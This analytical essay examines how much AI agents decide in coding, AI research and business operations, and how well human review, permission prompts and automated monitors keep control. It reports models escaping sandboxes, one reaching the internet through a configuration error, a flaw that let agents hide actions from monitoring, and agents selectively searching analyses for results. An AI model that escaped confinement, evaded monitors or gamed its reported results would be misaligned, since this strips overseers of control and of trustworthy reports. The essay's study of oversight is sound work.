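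Even an accurate figure for the share of code lines AI wrote would not measure the share of decisions it made. Suppose a programmer at a shop tells an agent to pay all refunds under $50 automatically, and the agent writes 400 lines of code to do it. In a second case, she asks only for faster refunds, and the agent itself comes up with automatic payment and the $50 limit, again in 400 lines. AI wrote every line in both cases, but it chose the rule that commits the shop's money only in the second.

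Anthropic describes its own work in terms closer to the second case, saying that people there supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. How much decision-making this hands to AI depends on the method. Letting AI choose how to sort a list hardly matters, but letting it choose which customers get paid without review might. Line counts don't distinguish between these choices, so measuring who made the planning decisions would require a different kind of record.

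### Does more code mean more output?

Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Because merged code rose eightfold, Claude could write 80 percent of it without any fall in the amount from other sources. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, and Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of them, the other 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. The number of lines from other sources fell only if Claude's share is above 87.5 percent (author's arithmetic). Claude's share may well be that high, and one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. But a company can reach a very high AI share mostly by adding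 code that nobody would have written before. In one example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, so presumably nobody would have tried.

A year earlier, it was doubtful whether AI tools sped up experienced programmers. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is now mostly of historical interest.

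METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) refers to a follow-up to the original trial, in which returning developers finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 percent faster, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the experiment probably understated the benefit, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Their reluctance is a small sign of dependence, since some preferred not to work without AI even for pay, though they still could.

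*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period, though it is not a randomized trial. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90 percent of pull requests had a label crediting them to AI.

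AI probably caused only part of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same calendar month, they estimated that AI use had multiplied output by 1.46, not 2.09. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent gain was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. Because the company paid for unlimited use of the tools, they regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

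The developers do not seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers produced about twice as many new features. These measures do not show how useful the new code was.

The increase in code also changed who checked it. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that automated reviewers examined rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, people reviewed more than twice as many as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold (author's arithmetic). The share of changes that human reviewers commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. They still approved about half of all changes without a comment.

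A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. But each reviewer now had about twice as much to review, and overload is one of the conditions under which Aghion and Tirole expect a superior to lose real authority. The company's measure of success captured the faster output but not the change in who reviewed it. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the damage to quality looks limited so far. That share would not show, however, whether the people who maintain the code are slowly losing their understanding of it.

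Open-source AI projects show a weaker form of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations and finds that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the reviewed share fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

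Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now checks every proposed code change for bugs before it can be merged. In a test on past code, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, claude.ai. It is a useful addition to human review, but it would be a worrying replacement because it would miss the other two thirds. The essay does not specify whether a person must also approve every change.

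More code also doesn't necessarily give users much more software. Suppose a team that used to make 100 changes and 10 releases a year now makes 280 changes and 13 releases. The additional changes might make each release better, or they might be waiting for someone to test them.

### Eight times the code, twice the progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the company's output without relying on lines of code. It concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI.

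The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also have to take a lot on trust, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster.

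Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticized another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

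Even if the answers were accurate, overall progress would not speed up by the same amount, because one person's faster work may have to wait for computing power or for somebody else. Nobody knows how large this effect is. Anthropic once estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that it would take researchers working only about five times as fast.

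At the same company, within the same year, code per engineer was up eightfold, staff estimated a twelvefold gain, and the models improved about twice as fast. The three figures cover different periods, so they can't be compared exactly. The last is the closest to what the company is trying to produce, and it is much smaller than the other two. It is still a large effect for a company to get from its own product. METR was told that the faster improvement came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working fully on its own.

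### Research that Claude "leads"

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of several figures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale's levels. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, "collaborates", it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use with no human involved.

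Anthropic says Claude led 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was at level 5 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). AI was therefore a closely directed collaborator on about two thirds of the work (author's arithmetic).

The word "leads" is easy to misunderstand. Work at level 4 starts from a person's prompt, so a person has already decided what to work on. Ghaffary, though, writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "drives" this work, which sounds as though Claude chooses where the research goes. The level is also vague about what the person does after the prompt. On Feng and colleagues' scale, someone who supervises could be a consultant, an approver or an observer, and these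 roles differ in how much the person decides.

A bigger weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, based on Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might read an agent's confident progress report and conclude that the agent led the project, when a researcher had steered it away from bad ideas in ways the records don't show. The rise from February to August is more believable than the level, because it would still be real if the ratings were too generous by the same amount all year. This assumes that neither the rating method nor people's habits of writing things down changed much. Outside researchers could check the ratings by interviewing staff and then rating a random sample of the same projects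 themselves. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures.

METR, an outside organization with access to Anthropic's evidence, interpreted some of it differently from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

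Two experiments in Anthropic's essay give a better idea of what Claude decides within a project. In the first, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the result was no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 percent meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. A precise score makes this kind of delegation fairly safe because people can check whether they got what they asked for, but few research problems have one.

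The other experiment tested judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Its best model in April 2026 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for a model from November. Because people had gone wrong in all of these cases, the company also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged both tests. The results suggest that a researcher who always followed Claude's advice would lose more by giving up her strong choices than she would gain by avoiding detours, and she would not know in advance which she was doing.

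OpenAI similarly said on September 6, 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, not just an intern, by March 2028.

Independent evidence is scarce. Outsiders could gather more by giving agents the research questions of unpublished papers and asking the papers' authors to judge the results. The authors might be hard on an approach that differs from their own, but after months on the same questions, they would know enough to reject work that a manager might accept after seeing only working code and a tidy write-up.

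### Whether the companies can stop

At Anthropic, most day-to-day blocking of AI agents' actions is automated. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month (author's arithmetic). A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which selects about 50 for a person to examine.

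OpenAI has tried stopping its agents altogether. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed-off testing environment. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, including their use inside the company.

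The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and announced this on October 23. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to continue doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

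This is evidence that a company that relies heavily on AI can take access away from its best systems. Managers decided to do it, the systems stayed off, and one of the restrictions remained after the pause ended. In Critch's and Christiano's stories, people can no longer do this by the time they want to.

The pause was also an easy test in some respects. It covered only the most capable models, so it does not show how OpenAI would manage with no AI. It lasted 11 days, which is too short for staff to lose their programming skills or for many customers to leave over the delay. OpenAI also used AI to end the pause. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the outside. Human security staff might have found the same weaknesses, but probably not by October 1. A company that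 relies on agents for this work can still switch its agents off, but it may find it hard to restart them without trusting some of them.

Managers also cannot stop actions they do not notice. In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

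At these companies, people still set the research goals, while AI systems write much of the code and increasingly choose the method. When a system has to be stopped, automated monitors do it in most routine cases, though OpenAI's managers withdrew the company's best models for 11 days. Failures could affect the security of other organizations' computers.

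## Who decides when a person works with a coding agent

The transcript of a session with a coding agent records the person's instructions and everything the agent did in response, so it can show who made the choices behind the code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026.

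### Most of the plan, little of the execution

In a session, a person writes a prompt, and Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands. When Claude stops, the person writes another prompt. A typical session has about four of these turns. Writing, fixing or testing code made up 56 percent of sessions. In the others, people ran software, planned changes, analysed data or wrote documents.

Anthropic's researchers had a language model read each transcript and list all the meaningful decisions. The model classified each one as a planning decision (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or an execution decision (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), then attributed it to the person or to Claude.

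| Decision | Kind | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Match each refund to a bank payment | Planning | Bookkeeper |
| Flag differences of more than $1 | Planning | Bookkeeper |
| Stop when the March accounts balance | Planning | Bookkeeper |
| Leave out refunds that are still pending | Planning | Claude |
| Write the program in Python | Execution | Claude |
| Put it in a new file | Execution | Claude |
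| Search by order number first | Execution | Claude |
| Run it on a copy of the accounts | Execution | Bookkeeper |

The bookkeeper made 75 percent of the planning decisions and 25 percent of the execution decisions. In the real sessions, the averages were about 70 and 20 percent. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

That describes the average fairly, but the percentages weight every decision equally. If the shop's worst errors are in its pending refunds, Claude's one planning decision mattered more than the bookkeeper's three. Execution decisions can also have high stakes. "Which commands to run" covers both listing the files in a folder and deleting a customer database, which may be impossible to undo.

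The number of actions Claude takes per prompt is a cruder measure of delegation, but it requires no judgement about who decided what. Claude took around 10 actions per prompt on average, and more than 100 for some prompts. It took about 8 when people made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions.

Claude also rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules the program must enforce and catches a case it gets wrong. Claude took about 5 actions per prompt in novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its value, the person's occupation and a few other factors, each step up the scale went with only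 9 percent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that would compound to about 41 percent more (author's arithmetic).

This pattern is mildly reassuring because the people who let Claude do the most between prompts tend to be those best able to judge the result. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the superior approves proposals without checking them because she knows too little. Only about 15 percent of novices' sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or higher. But the expertise ratings come from the same transcripts as the outcomes. One sign of expertise is that the person corrects Claude more than Claude corrects her, so a session that goes badly for other reasons could make her look like a novice.

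### What the transcripts leave out

It is hard to check who made the decisions in a coding session. Anthropic compared some of its classifications with data that Claude Code records automatically, and more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. This confirms what kind of work people did, but not who made the decisions. Because sessions can be too long and complex for people to label reliably, the company also compared its classifiers with a stronger model, which agreed on the majority of sessions. Both models could still make the same mistake, such as treating every suggestion a person accepted as that person's own decision.

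The analysis also excludes non-interactive use, in which a program starts Claude and nobody is there to answer questions. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. A person can still write the plan beforehand but can't make execution decisions during the run, so people probably make less than 20 percent of execution decisions across all use.

The company also couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards, so a session that produced a discarded prototype counts as much as one that changed a hospital's booking system. Some signs suggest that the stakes are rising. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27 percent. However, the 70 and 20 percent figures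 are averages over the whole period, so they can't show whether people are giving up more of the planning over time.

### The same blog post in two products

Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 rates autonomy, meaning how much Claude decides on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations score low because the request largely determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations score high because Claude has to choose among many acceptable versions.

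The report compares Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork combined. Cowork is another product in which Claude can work on its own for long periods. Claude Code had the higher autonomy rating for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of that difference is explained by the different kinds of output people produced. The rest, roughly 0.25 points (author's arithmetic), arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same tasks.

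Blog posts are the clearest example. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Over 13 rounds, a person has many chances to object to the angle, the order of the points or the tone. With one prompt, they have to settle these beforehand or leave them to Claude. A long prompt with an outline and sample paragraphs could settle a good deal, so the number of rounds is only a rough guide to how much the person decided.

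Among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model line, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so its more frequent use of Anthropic's best models doesn't fully explain why people delegate more in it. This fits Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy depends on how developers design a system as well as on how capable it is. If Feng and colleagues are right, a company can change how much its employees delegate by changing the software they use, even if the model stays the same. The comparison doesn't prove this, because people choose which product to use, and someone who wants a finished post with no discussion may choose Claude Code for that reason.

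### Whose judgement the plan reflects

An agent may have determined a person's choice even when the transcript shows the person making it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand their work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* All three are at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

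In one experiment, 50 professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating how much an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, with instructions not to distort the data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

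Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A coin flip decided which option that was. Analysts picked a given option in about 86 of 100 cases when the agent favoured it and in about 14 of 100 when the agent favoured the alternative. The coin flip therefore determined roughly 72 of every 100 choices, and the other 28 would have been the same either way.

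According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, among analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued for one, 60 percent switched when the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent switched when it agreed. Most analysts were unaware of this influence or did not mention it. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

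The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54 percent of analysts supported expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36 percent when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. But the agent's leanings on the four choices of method predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. If it holds up, the agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the method, and an official who reserved only the final decision for herself would have kept less authority than she thought.

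The study was small, nothing real depended on the result, and, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts' deference may have been reasonable. If two methods are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by going along with the agent and avoids an argument. Deference could still do harm across a whole profession, because analysts learn which results depend on the choice of method by disagreeing about methods, and they would stop learning this if they all followed the same model.

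In everyday use, a coding agent may favour an option even though nobody has randomly assigned it one. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers with different stories about what the numbers measured, and some agents analysed them differently, most clearly in a medical task. According to the paper, records of decisions rarely include the beliefs behind such choices. Agents in ordinary sessions may argue less for their preferred option than those in the trial did, but the finding that people make 70 percent of planning decisions probably still overstates how much of the planning reflects their own judgement.

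### Ninety-seven percent approval

People can also control an agent by rejecting what it proposes. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each file write and shell command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). This made the user an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97 percent of these prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

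Anthropic published these figures in August to justify replacing permission prompts with automated checks. It also sells models built to work for hours without interruption, which are less useful if they often stop to ask permission. So it had a commercial reason to present human approval as a weak safeguard.

The gap between the rejection rates for commands (3 percent) and plans (39 percent) still seems informative, since the same company counted both. People apparently exercise real authority over plans, which fits the finding that they make most of the planning decisions. But plans are easier to read than shell commands and more open to differences of taste, and a person who rejects a plan may only want one step changed. Most of the commands were probably safe, which could also explain why people rejected so few.

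A better test is to add commands that a careful reader would certainly refuse. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for Anthropic and gave them a coding task in a test environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt would not have run anything harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

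Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the planted command. Testers caught about 17 percent of planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, testers who approved commands late in a session still had the right to refuse but had almost none of the knowledge they needed to use it well.

These testers may have been less careful than developers usually are, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, and a harmful command in real work may look ordinary. The decline over a session is less certain than the low average, because each tester saw only one planted command, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

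Many real users had already stopped reviewing every command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely. The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw.

### From approver to observer

Anthropic introduced automated checks in March 2026 as an option called auto mode, which at first required an administrator's approval. On August 14 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. On October 22 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on these plans the following week, extending the change beyond programmers. According to Anthropic's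 documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan in recent versions, unless a setting changes this.

Anthropic's staff switched to auto mode earlier. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that employees told him "almost every single person" at the company uses it.

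This means most commands now run by default without waiting for the user's approval, so she mostly observes. She can still interrupt Claude or switch back to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut.

For routine steps, letting software authorize commands instead of a person looks like sensible delegation. If developers catch one dangerous command in seven, and fewer as the day goes on, they had already lost most of their real authority over commands. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands that the testers approved. Removing the prompts may also help people exercise authority, because someone who no longer answers a hundred prompts a day has more attention left for the plan. However, the change could be an early step toward loss of control, since people no longer authorize each command. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions during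 high-stakes changes to live systems.

A less obvious drawback of automated checks is that the vendor largely defines which actions are too dangerous to run. Park argued that a firm using a language model gives some authority to the company that trained it. A default safety check from the same company adds to that authority. Customers can adjust the rules, but most people leave defaults alone, and those who never see an approval prompt have little occasion to wonder whether the rules suit them.

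With fewer checks along the way, people depend more on reviewing the finished work, and independent evidence suggests that this review is also hard to keep up with. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, people reviewed a shrinking share of code changes as agents wrote more of them. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on an internal study, describes a similar problem at Anthropic, where by August the agents that staff directed were running six times as long as the staff worked. In some teams, reading everything the agents produced could take more than half the working week.

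Some choices also don't show in the finished work. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) studied agents that analyse data and can try many defensible methods with little effort before reporting one. Many of the final reports in its experiments passed a review of their methods even though the agents had searched selectively for a result. A software reviewer has the advantage of being able to run and test the program, but tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for. The bookkeeper's program would pass every test she wrote and still leave out the pending refunds.

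Companies could test their reviewers by planting errors in finished changes and removing them before release. Repeating the test every few months would show whether reviewers catch fewer errors as they review more changes.

People working with a coding agent usually set the goal and make most of the planning choices, sometimes influenced by the agent, while the agent chooses most of the steps. They can interrupt or undo the work and often reject plans, but they seldom stop individual commands, which automated checks increasingly do for them. A mistake may only mean discarding a script, or it may affect a live system that other people depend on.

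## Agents deployed in business operations

A programmer can run an agent's code and quickly see whether it works. Businesses also use agents for work that is much harder to check, such as insurance paperwork, personnel questions and customer complaints. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 such agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 were about deployed systems, either in full use or in a pilot with real users.

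### Ten steps at a time

In the survey, 68 percent of deployed agents carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47 percent carried out fewer than five. For 74 percent, the builders relied on people to check whether the outputs were correct. 92.5 percent mainly served people rather than other software. About half of all agents served the company's own employees, and 40 percent served customers.

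The last figure is the weakest evidence of human control. Pan and colleagues write that serving human users enables direct oversight. That is true when an employee asks an agent for a report and reads it. A customer who asks a shop's agent for a refund is also a human user, but she has little reason to object if it pays her too much. The limit on steps is better evidence, though it doesn't limit how much is at stake. An agent could look up an order, check the delivery record and send $5,000 in three steps.

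In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent worked within a sequence of tasks that staff had laid out beforehand. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox with strict automated tests. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates failures in live computer systems, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, but engineers carry it out.

Teams impose these limits mainly because they can't yet rely on the agents. An agent may plan the same job differently on different days, and each additional step adds a chance of error. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task succeeds 82 percent of the time and a fifty-step task 36 percent (author's arithmetic). The decline may be less steep in practice because agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, but companies still have good reason to have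 a person check the work early.

These companies also lose little by waiting for a person to check an agent's work. Two thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 in the case studies could work in the background. Most of these businesses did not yet face the pressure described in stories of gradual loss of control, in which people give up their checks because rivals act faster.

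Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, but their own evidence gives some reason to doubt this. Of the builders who ranked their challenges, 38 percent put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, while only 3 percent put transparency and governance first. If teams keep people involved because agents make mistakes, they will have less reason to do so as agents improve.

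### An insurance approval

One team's agent helps clinicians prepare and obtain insurance approvals. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order. It completes each step by itself but can't change the goal or skip a step.

Mistakes are hard to find because there is no equivalent of a software test for an insurance request. The team may learn of an error only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. The team therefore has a language model rate its confidence in each output. Human experts review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

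This is a sensible use of expensive experts, but the scoring model determines most of what they see. For example, if the model flags 200 of 1,000 requests and the experts sample 5 percent of the rest, they examine 240 and don't see the other 760. The nurse who uses the agent may still read those, though perhaps without an expert's knowledge. If the model is overconfident about one rare disease, most of the faulty requests about it will be among the 760. The random sample is the experts' main protection against this, so its size matters a lot.

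All of the study's percentages come from small groups. Respondents could skip any question, so the figure on steps covers 60 systems and the figure on human checking covers 31. Pan and colleagues found participants largely through their professional networks and events for agent developers, and the case-study teams were mostly in the Americas. They also looked for successful deployments, so failed projects are missing. They describe the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study is more useful for explaining why teams restrict agents than for estimating how many agents have restrictions.

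### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) relies on records of use instead of builders' accounts. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and used Claude to classify each one. The calls came from software that customers had built with Claude through the company's programming interface.

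Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance, online commerce and other fields each made up no more than a few percent. About 80 percent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

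The 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper limit on what Claude could infer from the calls. Anthropic's checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. For instance, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for an instruction from a user. However, a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Human involvement was lower for the most complex goals, at 67 percent of calls, than for the simplest, at 87 percent.

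The 0.8 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because the study counted individual actions rather than tasks. An agent that checks prices and stock 99 times and then pays a supplier $40,000 has made 100 tool calls, only one of them irreversible. If every task followed this pattern, every task would end in a payment, but only 1 percent of calls would be irreversible. In this sample, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 actions (author's arithmetic). Some of these may have been tests, since Anthropic couldn't tell, for example, whether the cryptocurrency trades that some agents ordered took place.

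The company measured running times in Claude Code, where it can follow a whole session. The median turn, from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users joined.

New users let Claude run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. These figures predate the switch to automated permission checks as the default, so manual approval is probably much rarer now. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent and step in when it matters.

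That is partly convincing, but users made only 32 percent of interruptions to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. They made others because Claude was slow or they already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform Claude in about 3 turns out of 100 (author's arithmetic).

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that people can continue to oversee AI agents effectively. An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, its use of tools and its earlier actions, but the agent works faster than she can read. If she rarely has to step in, she also loses the skill and the knowledge of the situation that she would need to do so. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

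Anthropic warns that requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues agree that routine approvals wear people out, but they want developers to add pauses at well-chosen points. They also want employers to rotate overseers and keep them practised in the underlying work. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation.

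### Could the models handle more?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this on three findings. The longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily rather than jumping whenever a new model came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, far longer than almost any Claude Code turn.

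The third comparison is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's figure is the time a person would need for a task, which a model might finish in minutes. It is also the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, in tests where failure has no consequences. Claude Code became more capable over the months covered by the staff data, so people may have intervened less because it needed less help, not because they had been holding it back. The steady growth in long turns is better evidence, though product improvements and more ambitious users could also explain it.

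"Handle" is also ambiguous, because a model may be able to finish a job without being reliable enough to do it unsupervised. A 90 percent success rate is excellent for drafting a database query that somebody will test, but terrible for paying suppliers. The builders whom Pan and colleagues interviewed were limiting agents mostly because of reliability, so at least some of the unused autonomy is ordinary caution. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to call this unused autonomy an overhang.

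If Anthropic is right, however, companies could give agents much more authority just by changing some settings, which can be much faster than waiting for a better model to be trained.

### Automating a task

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 examined business use through transcripts from the company's programming interface. It classified 77 percent of them as automation and 12 percent as augmentation. Automation includes handing Claude a whole task or letting it repeat a task with feedback on the results. Augmentation includes refining work with Claude and using it to learn. The split was nearly even in ordinary chats on Claude.ai. The January 2026 edition found that automation was still dominant in the programming interface.

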